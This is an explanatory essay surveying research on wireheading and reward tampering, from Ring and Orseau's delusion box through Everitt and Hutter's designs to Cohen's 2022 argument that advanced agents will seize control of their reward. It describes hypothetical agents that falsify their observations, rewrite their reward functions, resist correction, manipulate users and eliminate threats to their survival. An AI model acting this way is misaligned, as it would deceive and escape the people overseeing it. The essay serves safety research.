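# Michael K. Cohen's reward intervention argument and earlier research on wireheading

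## Wireheading and two results of 2011

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), wireheading means getting a high reward by controlling the reward signal instead of doing what the designers meant the signal to encourage. The worry concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program called an agent chooses actions to get as much reward as it can over time. The reward is a number the agent receives. In 2022 Michael K. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards would probably take control of how those rewards reach it, and that people would not survive this. Cohen calls this takeover "intervening in the provision of reward."

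Two papers from a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn and plan in any domain) laid some of the groundwork. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) argued that a reward-seeking agent able to rewrite its own inputs would do so. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed an agent that has to find out what its goal is instead of collecting rewards.

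### Reward as something the agent observes

An RL agent sends an action to its environment, the environment sends back an observation, and the cycle repeats. The reward is part of the observation and has no separate, protected route to the agent. In the formal model, each observation is a pair (õ, r), where r is a reward between 0 and 1 and õ is everything else the agent perceives. So whatever can change the agent's observations can also change its reward.

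Both 2011 papers build on AIXI, an idealized RL agent that Hutter defined. AIXI starts without knowing which environment it is in. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives a program of n bits the weight 2^(−n), discards the programs that conflict with its history so far, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no other agent has a higher expected reward under that weighting. Another agent can still get more reward in a particular environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. Theorists use it anyway because if AIXI goes wrong in some way, more intelligence will not fix the problem.

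### The rat and the wire

The idea behind the name goes back to brain research at McGill University in the 1950s. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, reprints Olds's own account. Olds had aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain and missed, hitting a nerve pathway elsewhere. Whenever the rat went to one corner of a large box, the experimenter gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back. Olds then withheld food from the rat for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms and the stimulus halfway down the right one. The rat learned to go to the stimulus and always stopped there, never going on to the food. Rats that could work a lever stimulated their own brains about once every five seconds. With electrodes in certain parts of the hypothalamus, the rate reached 2,000 times an hour.

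Olds and Milner (1954) published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven later called people with such implants wireheads, and AI researchers adopted the word. The analogy to RL agents is close. Bill Hibbard (2013) points out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the rat's action sends current to its reward center, and that the action of Ring and Orseau's agent raises the reward the agent observes.

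### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into two parts. The inner environment is the world as it is. The delusion box sits between that world and the agent, and lets the agent rewrite its own inputs before it receives them. On every step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the inner environment's output and passes the result to the agent. At first the program leaves everything unchanged. The box stands for any real-world means by which an agent could alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

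They then work out what four agents would do with the box. All four plan the way AIXI does, but they differ in how far ahead they look and in their utility function, the rule that assigns a number to how well things have gone.

The reward-seeking agent's utility is the reward in its latest observation. It can program the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, on every step. Whether it does so depends on the probability p that it assigns to the box. Let r be the average reward the agent expects per step if it leaves the box alone.

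- If the agent tries the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and, at worst, 0 if it does not. The expected value is at least p.
- If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r if the box exists and, at best, 1 if it does not. The expected value is at most p·r + (1 − p).

The agent is sure to prefer the box once p > p·r + 1 − p. Collecting the terms in p gives p(2 − r) > 1, or

p > 1/(2 − r).

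The threshold is 1/1.5, about 0.67, when r = 0.5, and 1/1.1, about 0.91, when r = 0.9. An agent that already does well by honest work must therefore be more confident about the box before it switches.

These thresholds are upper limits, because the derivation assumes the worst about trying the box and the best about leaving it alone. If honest work instead earns r whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt to use one earns nothing, the agent switches as soon as p exceeds r, which is 0.5 and 0.9 in the two examples. If a failed attempt loses no reward, the agent switches at any p above zero.

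Ring and Orseau state their more important assumption in a footnote. They suppose that the agent has already explored its environment and that its estimate of p is as high as the argument needs. They therefore show what a well-informed agent would do with a box, but not that a given agent would come to believe in one. They also openly offer "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems, with proofs only where they could give them.

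The goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations satisfy some goal, and the value halves with every step of delay. The agent can therefore have the box play back the shortest string of observations that meets the goal. If that string has length s and reaching the goal without the box takes l steps, the agent uses the box when p > 2^(s − l). For example, if the agent could fake a goal in three steps but would need ten to reach it without the box, the threshold is 1/128, which is under one percent.

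The prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, also uses the box. The real world is complicated, so the agent makes errors in predicting it, but it makes none when the box puts out a sequence the agent has chosen. The agent also makes fewer mistakes in learning that there is a box than in learning everything about the world behind it.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to avoid the box. Its utility rises as it rules out hypotheses about its environment, so it scores best on observations it did not expect. The box runs the agent's own program, so once the agent has established that the box exists, the box's output rules out no further hypotheses. The inner environment can still produce unexpected observations, which the box would hide. Ring and Orseau claim only that the optimal version of this agent, which already knows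 the true environment, will not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave in much the same way. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Its narrow goal seems a serious drawback, since people want machines that do things other than satisfy curiosity. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, similarly objects that the design is too specialized to help with the variety of agents people will want to build.

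### From reward to survival

In this first model the agent is immortal, and the inner environment cannot affect the program in the box. For their second result, Ring and Orseau drop the immortality. They place the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can now read and overwrite it, while an outside device of unlimited speed still runs whatever code is there. For comparison they define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 on each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

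Their claim is that the optimal reward-seeking agent and the optimal survival agent behave identically. They argue it for a special case with two conditions:

- The code can take only two forms. One is the original RL agent. The other is a "simpleton" that sends the same action forever and makes the box show a reward of 0.
- The agent can fake its reward without losing sight of the world. Everything the inner environment puts out, including the true reward, fits into the part of the observation that the agent leaves alone.

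An optimal agent has the box show a reward of 1 on every step while its code is intact. Once the simpleton has replaced the code, the reward is 0. Reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code has survived, which is also how the survival agent's utility function is defined. Because the two agents also look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions.

The argument depends on what the simpleton does. If this replacement program left the box running at 1, the reward would continue after the original agent was gone, and the two utility functions would no longer favor the same behavior. Ring and Orseau think the point holds more widely and that a learning agent should end up behaving the same way, but the argument itself covers only an agent that already knows its environment, in a world with two possible programs. It does show that once an agent has a secure source of maximum reward, it can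 gain more only by keeping that source, which may involve the rest of the world. Discussing how a mortal goal-seeking agent might reach a safe state, Ring and Orseau suggest "hiding", "eliminating threats" and "negotiating with the environment". This is close to Cohen's later argument, though they draw no conclusion about what would happen to people.

Hutter's answer seems different at first. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he imagined an AIXI robot let loose in society and asked whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system. He answered "likely no", because the robot would die and its long-term reward would be small, and referred readers to Ring and Orseau. They had also compared the box with drug use, but noted where the comparison fails. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer perceive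 the world, much like a human addict. The reward-seeking agent needs to falsify only one number. It can still reason and take in information, so it need not die or lose long-term reward as Hutter predicted, which makes it a more serious concern than a rat that ignores its food. Hutter also listed the possibility that AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward, which requires no box.

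### Dewey's value learner

Dewey starts from I. J. Good's theory of an intelligence explosion, in which machines more intelligent than people repeatedly improve themselves. If that happens, how well human values fare depends on the machines' goals. Dewey argues that, in the real world, RL can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. People use reward as a means to get something else done, so a machine that pursues the reward itself will often work at cross-purposes to them. As Hibbard summarizes it, the agent alters its environment, which includes the people who hand out the rewards, so that rewards arrive whether or not it achieves what its designers wanted.

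In his abstract, Dewey describes the conflict only as a mismatch of goals. He does not mention a fight for survival or resources there, and Ring and Orseau's second result goes further in this respect.

One alternative is the observation-utility maximizer. Its designers write down a utility function U over whole interaction histories, that is, over complete records of actions and observations, and the agent scores each possible action a by

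Σ_h P(h | past, a) · U(h),

where h runs over the possible histories up to some final step. An RL agent is the special case in which U adds up the rewards in h. The designers are free to choose a U in which no incoming number counts as success by itself. Nor does such an agent gain by tampering with U, since it judges every future, including futures in which it has a different U, by the one it has now. But if U looks only at observations, false observations will satisfy it, and Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is an example. The designers also have to write U correctly in advance.

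The value learner removes that last demand. It is uncertain what its utility function is and treats its experience as evidence about it. It scores an action by

Σ_h P(h | past, a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h).

The inner sum is the new part. For each possible future, the agent averages over the candidate utility functions, weighting each by its probability given everything that would have happened by then. *Value learners & wireheading*, a later essay on Dewey's design, illustrates the purpose of this with a drone that must bring someone a sandwich without knowing whether the person is at home or at work. If a delivery to the right place has utility 1 and each place has probability one half, a drone that judged plans by its present mixture of the two functions would score every delivery at 0.5, so finding out where the person is would not raise its score. A value learner would score the plan "find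 out, then deliver" at 1, minus any utility lost in finding out, because in each of those futures it would know which function was right.

Dewey does not specify P(U | h). He claims that a value learner can learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function, provided that people supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about it. Meeting that condition involves nearly all the difficulty of the original problem. Everitt and Hutter later met it by using reward itself as the evidence.

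How much protection the design gives depends on how the designers specify this term. The inner sum is a function of h, so, as *Value learners & wireheading* notes, a value learner is formally an observation-utility maximizer with a complicated U. It does not wirehead in the traditional sense, because the rule that updates its utility function is abstract, not a physical register it could overwrite. If the evidence comes from people, though, the agent may be able to influence them. The essay proposes testing for this by giving the agent an imaginary button that rewrites human brains and checking whether pressing it has positive expected utility. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some types of agent have such a motive to steer what they learn, and constructed an "indifferent" agent that does not. Approximation also causes problems. An agent that looks only N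 steps ahead has a reason to change itself to look N − 1 steps ahead at the next step and N − 2 after that, because its later selves would otherwise care about a stretch of the future that it ignores now.

### Utility computed on a model of the world

Hibbard responded to both 2011 papers with a different repair. He keeps a utility function that people specify, but has the agent compute it from a model of the world instead of from its observations. The agent first infers from its history h the most probable model q of its environment. It then works out which hidden states z of that model could lie behind the history, and averages:

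u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

He illustrates this with his own dogs. He cannot see them but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their happiness, not any picture of it. A film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes is true.

In the simpler of his two worked examples, the agent directly observes a single bit of the environment, which keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the bit. It also has a small delusion box, a switch that replaces its observation of the bit with a value it chooses. During a training period the agent flips the switch for a step or two, releases it, and sees the old value return. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the model the agent learns has one variable for the bit and another for the observation.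 Its utility function is then defined in terms of the bit. With the switch off, the agent can predict the bit on three steps out of four and guess on the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. With the switch on permanently, it would have to guess on every step and would average 0.5, so it leaves the switch off.

This agent prefers true observations to false ones because it needs information. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to make observations, so its utility function gives it no reason to prefer true ones. He also proves that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function, assuming that it changes itself only for a strict gain and that the environment can neither read nor write its program. Ring and Orseau drop the second assumption in their survival result.

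Hibbard's two examples are not a proof about a class of agents, and he does not present them as one. The larger weakness is that the designers must specify what they want before the model exists. They might write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent must later find what in its learned model corresponds to "John Smith" and to "healthy". Hibbard assumes an algorithm that does this matching. The specification may fit nothing in the model, or several things, and the match may change as the agent keeps learning.

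## Everitt and Hutter on reward tampering, 2016 to 2021

Ring and Orseau had asked what various agents would do with a delusion box. From 2016, Tom Everitt of the Australian National University, working with Hutter and others, looked for designs that would leave an agent with no reason to use one.

### Reward as evidence

Dewey had left open what should count as evidence about a value learner's utility function. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the reward itself. In their model the agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s of the world. A judge who knows the true utility function sends out the true utility of s as a reward. The agent receives a number r, which may be different if its action has interfered with the sensor. The agent has two sets of beliefs: B predicts the states and rewards it will observe, and C gives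 each candidate utility function u a probability of being the true one. It scores an action by

V(a) = Σ_{s,r} B(s | a) · B(r | s) · Σ_u C(u | s, r) · u(s).

This change alone does not alter the agent's behavior. Once the agent has seen reward r in state s, it rules out every utility function that does not give s the value r. The inner sum therefore always equals r, and the agent maximizes expected reward like any other RL agent. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth 1. A neutral result is worth 0 in both cases. The program's best plan is to lose on purpose and jam its sensor at 1, because it then concludes from the jammed reading that losing is worth 1.

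Their repair is to restrict the agent's actions. It may take an action only if, in every state that could follow, both sets of beliefs give each reward the same probability: B(r | s) = C(r | s). Losing with a jammed sensor fails this test. The agent is certain that it will observe a 1, but its beliefs about utility give a 1 only a probability of 1/3. For the actions that pass, the agent cannot expect the reward to push its beliefs about u in any particular direction, and the score becomes

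V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) · Σ_u C(u) · u(s).

The observed reward r no longer appears in the calculation. Losing now scores 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so the program avoids it. The program still learns from the rewards it receives, and nobody has to list the actions that count as wireheading.

The designers must supply a C that agrees with B wherever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving C from a few states where the designers know the sensor is accurate. Two well-chosen states were enough in their toy simulation, which had seven reward levels and ten candidate utility functions. They also assume that at least one action passes the test and that the sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. The test does not catch every falsification. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes after a neutral result, because the agent expected a 0 anyway. The proof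 covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and they left longer sequences as an open problem.

### When the reward channel is corrupt

Sensors also fail when no one has tampered with them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. They model this by giving every state s a true reward Ṙ(s) and a corruption function C_s. The agent observes only

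R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

C_s turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged in an honest state. Everitt and his coauthors measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that fully knows the environment.

Their first result is an impossibility theorem. If no form of corruption can be ruled out, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function makes the observed rewards the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. In the same way, the robot cannot know whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for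 baking cakes.

Even if corruption is assumed to be rare, an agent that treats reward as evidence can perform badly. With only two corrupt states among a hundred risky ones, its average regret can be 0.99 per step, as bad as an ordinary RL agent's. It observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence against a corrupt state's high reward. The 2016 design avoided this problem by assuming that the sensor was accurate to begin with.

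Richer information helps because it lets the agent cross-check a state's reward from other states, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe either from one state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, since most of those 2q-plus observations must be right. By this standard, stories about human values and careful human evaluations are good sources under fairly realistic assumptions. An agent that infers people's goals from their actions is a borderline case, because it learns mostly about states close to the one it is in.

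When cross-checking is impossible, partial randomization can help. A quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If high-reward states are common and corrupt ones rare, it will probably pick an uncorrupted one. If two states in a hundred are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.26.

Everitt and colleagues tested a quantilizing agent on a 25-tile grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and up to four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, observed an average reward of 0.924 but earned a true reward of only 0.009. The quantilizing agent, using the theory's recommended threshold, observed 0.915 and earned 0.765. With a single goal tile it earned 0.049, so the method depends heavily on good options outnumbering corrupt ones.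 Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and that its actions cannot change how a state corrupts reward. An agent that builds itself a delusion box violates the second assumption.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

The later papers represent the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph with three kinds of nodes. A square is a decision, a diamond is the utility that the agent maximizes, and a circle is anything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. An arrow into a decision instead shows what the agent knows when it decides.

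*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which a program chooses which posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. In the diagram, "posts" is a square, "the user's opinion" a circle and "clicks" a diamond. One arrow runs from posts to clicks, since some posts attract more clicks than others. Two more run from posts to opinion and from opinion to clicks.

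The designers want to know whether the program has a reason to manipulate the user's opinion. Everitt and colleagues call such a reason an instrumental control incentive. To define it for a variable X, they imagine that the agent's decision could affect X and nothing else. If changing the decision would still change the expected utility, under every optimal policy, then the incentive exists. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows this incentive exactly when it contains a directed path

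decision → … → X → … → utility.

The path from posts through opinion to clicks meets this condition. The program might show posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The designers can remove the incentive by rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes. Changing the user's opinion then has no effect on utility.

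An earlier test, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), required only a path from the variable to utility. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this test counted things the agent could never bring about, such as changing the user's prior opinions. The later test therefore starts the path at the decision.

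The test requires knowing the causal structure, and it doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. If there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numerical values in the model, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible, because those values may cancel it. These papers therefore establish which designs have an incentive to tamper and which do not. None of them estimates the probability that a real system will tamper or that a catastrophe will follow.

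The proof covers only one agent making one decision. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) aims to remove that restriction. The reward tampering work adds a second rule for agents that act repeatedly. If every path from a variable to utility runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to get better information from it.

### Changing the reward function

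In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021, first posted in 2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues apply these tools to two ways an agent can cheat. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes its reward, or the feedback that trains that program. In RF-input tampering, the agent leaves the reward function intact but falsifies the observations that the function takes as input.

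They illustrate the first with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is

θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area),

where each θ is either 1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent steps on the user's tile, both numbers change to what the user intended. Two other tiles flip the numbers directly. An optimal RL agent uses them to set both numbers to 1 and then collects rocks and diamonds alike. In the diagram, this is a path from the agent's first action through the next step's reward function to the reward.

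The proposed fix, current-RF optimization, goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 idea for programs that can rewrite themselves. At step k, the agent imagines possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function. It maximizes Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state and Θ_t the reward function at step t. The agent cannot affect Θ_k, because Θ_k was in place before it acted.

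The reward function may still change later, and the agent would then pursue a different goal. An agent that plans for this has a reason to protect its present reward function, so that its later actions keep serving that function. On the grid, such an agent avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it passes the user on its way, receives the correction and collects diamonds. It would not make a detour to be corrected, though, and it does not protect its reward function against accidents or other people.

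The result rests on three assumptions:

- The reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction. Only the agent that plans for changes needs this assumption.
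- The reward function scores states of the world, not later versions of itself.

The agent must also be able to look up what its reward function would give for states it has only imagined, while an ordinary RL agent just receives a number. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested a simplified version on a similar grid, where the agent could push words around to change the rules. They trained one estimate of future rocks and another of future diamonds, and the current rule determined which one the agent maximized. A standard RL agent soon learned to tamper and collected more reward, while the current-RF agent did not tamper and was much better at collecting diamonds. But the designers had told the current-RF agent which objects in its world made up the reward function and how to read them, whereas Cohen's 2022 argument concerns agents that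 must infer from experience what their reward depends on.

Judging everything by the present reward function has another drawback. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that has worked out that people disapprove of stealing before its reward function reflects this. The agent will probably steal anyway, and stop only when someone corrects it.

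### Feedback the agent cannot steer

An agent that took future corrections into account would not make this mistake, but it might try to influence the corrections. One remedy is to have the agent treat the intended reward function as a hidden fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The designers must then specify how feedback, including feedback the agent has tampered with, depends on that hidden fact. The agent cannot learn this relationship from experience, because it never observes the intended reward function.

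The counterfactual reward agent does not need this specification. The tampering paper traces the idea partly to Everitt's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, and the technical report that Everitt and Hutter published that year gives the mechanism. To judge a plan, the agent runs two simulations. The first predicts what will happen if it follows the plan. The second predicts what feedback it would have received if it had followed a fixed safe policy from the beginning. The agent then scores the first simulation with the reward function that this hypothetical feedback would have produced:

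score(h) = Σ_d P(d | safe policy) · R(h | d).

Here h is the future under the plan, d is a possible body of feedback under the safe policy, P is the agent's probability for d given everything it has seen, and R(h | d) is the reward that a predictor trained on d would give h. In the simplest case the feedback consists of rewards, so the agent judges its plans by the rewards it would have seen if it had behaved safely. The agent now gains nothing by manipulating the user, because the manipulation does not happen in the second simulation. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) had used the same technique to define an event that an agent cannot rig.

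On the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent works out that its reward function would then have favored diamonds, so it collects them. This works only if the agent has already explored the grid and learned how the user makes corrections. Someone must also choose the safe policy well, because feedback under a policy that never encounters relevant situations may teach the agent little. The second simulation takes extra computation. The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. It still has a reason to learn more about what the feedback would have been, and in a bad case it might interrogate the user by force.

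### Falsifying what the reward function sees

RF-input tampering is Ring and Orseau's delusion box in a new setting. In the grid version, the agent and its reward function see only four nearby tiles. The agent can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to this view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. If the agent uses the same view to find its way, the fake diamonds make navigation harder, which gives it some reason to keep the view accurate. It loses that reason if the reward function has its own separate camera.

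One remedy is to give the reward function the complete history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward function exists that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. But Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that designers who knew such a policy could program it directly.

Their other remedy develops Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from a model of the world. The agent trains a model to predict its future observations, and the reward function takes the model's current beliefs as input instead of the camera image. This works on the grid because the view starts out accurate and the agent can clear it again, so the model must track the real diamonds to predict well.

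However, the model can change. One version might encode 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so the same reward function would encourage opposite behavior. The agent may therefore try to preserve its current model, unless it plans as if that model will stay in use. Even then, the guarantee requires that the reward function interpret the beliefs correctly and that observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. It also assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

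The remedies for the two kinds of tampering can be combined in one agent. Everitt and colleagues prefer this to shielding the reward function from the agent, because they expect a capable enough agent to get around most defenses. They concede that designers would still have to write a good reward function after removing the incentive to tamper. They don't address harmful side effects or any goals an agent might have besides maximizing reward.

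## Cohen's 2022 argument that an advanced agent will seize its reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyze an idealized agent that has only the rewards it receives, with no reward function to look up. They find that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The message is the reward, and the referent is whatever the designers meant to reward. If the designers send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward, and no observation can refute this.

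Cohen restates the steps of the argument in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

### The box, the camera and the sheet of paper

In the interview, Cohen first assumes that the problem of measuring what people want is solved. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can write a program that simulates the real world for the agent, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number and then choose actions that raise it.

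To do this, the agent needs a world-model, which is a hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. Other models place the source of reward even closer to the agent, for example in the signal on the wire behind the camera.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the number in the picture matches the number on the box. Both models then fit every past reward equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot change their relative probability. But suppose the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.3. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.3, and the proximal model predicts 1. The program reads whatever number is in the picture, so the agent receives 1 and rejects the distal model.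 The test cannot favor the distal model, because the number on the box affects the reward only through the camera.

An agent that believed the distal model would try to improve the world, because by assumption nothing else raises the number on the box. If it believed the proximal model instead, it would have a reason to take control of what the camera sees.

One of the interviewers asked whether designers could hold up sheets of paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that they would need some signal for this, such as a button, and that the new data would then fit a slightly longer proximal model in which reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. Enough such tricks might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it. Cohen would like people to study this but does not claim that it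 works.

### Would the agent think about reward at all?

Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do. Cohen argues that it could not otherwise outperform them. To treat depressed patients better than a human therapist, for example, a program must be at least as good at guessing what causes a patient's depression and what might relieve it. The source of the reward is part of the environment, so Cohen expects the agent to form hypotheses about that too.

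Alex Turner disputes this last step in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that the training algorithm uses reward to change the agent's network, strengthening whatever computations came before the reward, and that the finished agent need not want reward or even have a concept of it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, such an agent would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Turner does not expect training to produce agents like this by default. An interviewer on Hear This Idea compared the idea to dog breeding. If a breeder always breeds from the dog that does best at some task, the dogs improve without learning that the breeder is selecting them.

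In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the claim to model-free policy gradient methods. These methods adjust a network toward actions that earned more reward, without using a learned model of the world to plan. Cohen's argument fits most naturally with agents that plan with such a model, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. They still conflict over language models, which developers commonly train with policy gradient methods.

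Cohen concedes that an agent could play superhuman chess by trying to win, without considering reward. In the essay, Cohen replies with the case of agents that must learn what they are supposed to achieve while they act. Suppose an agent is repeatedly given unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it must use the first few rounds to find out what produces reward and the rest to produce it. Turner's side answered that people manage this by starting with expectations about what counts as success in a game and updating them. Cohen replied that if reward is the measure of success, this is the same as deliberately optimizing reward. By this argument, an agent that does well in many environments must be able to optimize reward deliberately, and once it finds that this works in new games, it will try it elsewhere and find that it works there too.

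The video game example shows that an agent can pursue a score, but it is less clear that the agent would do so everywhere. A person can chase points for an evening and not care about them the next morning. An agent might likewise treat a score as useful evidence about one game and still prefer a finished task to a high reading. It might also avoid seizing the signal because it foresees that doing so would change its goals. Cohen's argument does not require the agent to value reward for its own sake, since an agent that pursues reward for any lasting reason would benefit from the same experiment. But it does require the pursuit to extend beyond the game to the equipment that delivers the score. Cohen's claim that it would is a prediction about what training selects for, and the video game example alone can't settle it.

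Cohen also thinks that Turner's side infers too much from the fact that people do not spend their lives maximizing dopamine. People have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that they did not learn from rewards, so they are not pure reinforcement learners. This weakens the human example as evidence for Turner's view, but it does not show that an artificial network would pursue reward.

### When a test is worth running

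Assumption 2 is that an advanced agent planning under uncertainty will probably understand the benefits and drawbacks of learning and act rationally on that understanding. Cohen finds it hard to see how an agent could be extremely competent while choosing poorly what to learn. He thinks the assumption can fail, since he has designed a theoretical agent that violates it, but he expects ordinary progress in RL to produce agents that satisfy it unless someone makes a special effort to prevent this.

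Assumption 3 is that the agent does not start with a large bias against the proximal model. The agent only has to take that model seriously enough to test it, even if it favors another. Whether it does depends on its surroundings. Cohen's example of an agent for which the assumption fails is one that has only seen chessboards. This agent can explain its rewards with the short hypothesis that "the world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward." The proximal model has to add the Earth, a computer simulating chess, and a memory cell that records who won, so the agent would consider it too elaborate to be worth testing.

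An agent that does useful work in the real world already has to understand computers and cameras, so the proximal model adds little to what it must represent. Cohen also argues that an agent that dismissed this reasonable hypothesis without evidence would probably dismiss many others, which would make it less capable. People can still get valuable results from agents confined to small artificial worlds, as they did with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Cohen expects people to confine agents this way less often, because a very advanced agent could pick out such useful subproblems better than its operators.

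Assumption 4 is that the agent loses little by running the test, whichever of the two models is true. The agent can choose the available experiment that loses it the least, so the operators would have to block every low-loss experiment to make it lose much by testing. Cohen doubts that people could do this to an agent much more inventive than they are. The loss also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. For a myopic agent, which cares only about rewards in the near future, even a short experiment uses up much of the time that matters.

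A made-up illustration shows how the last three assumptions work together. An agent earns 0.6 per step by honest work and gives the proximal model a probability of 0.1. Testing it takes three steps, during which the agent earns nothing. If the proximal model is right, the agent can keep a 1 in front of the camera from then on and gain an extra 0.4 per step. Over T steps, the test is worth running if

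0.1 · 0.4 · (T − 3) > 3 · 0.6,

that is, if T is greater than 48. Over five steps, the expected gain is 0.08 and the cost is 1.8, so the agent should keep working. Over a million steps, the expected gain is about 40,000 and the cost is still 1.8. But if the agent gave the proximal model only one chance in a billion, as a chess agent might, the expected gain over a million steps would be about 0.0004, and it should not bother.

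In an appendix to the essay, Cohen concedes that such a test must also be possible for the argument to hold. An agent that knows it will never see another reward cannot run one, because the two models no longer make different predictions about anything it could observe. It would have to act on a weighted average of both. Cohen excuses the omission "on a technicality", since an impossible test can count as an infinitely expensive one, but admits that he should have stated the two conditions separately. The added condition matters in practice because developers often stop sending rewards once training ends. Cohen expects few developers to stop them for advanced agents, because continued learning is so useful.

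### What changes from the earlier work

Ring and Orseau assumed their agent's belief in the delusion box, while Cohen tries to explain how an agent would come to hold such a belief. In the illustration, a probability of 0.1 is enough to make the experiment worthwhile, and the agent acquires the belief from the result. He replaces their assumption about the agent's final beliefs with weaker ones about its initial beliefs and its opportunities to test them.

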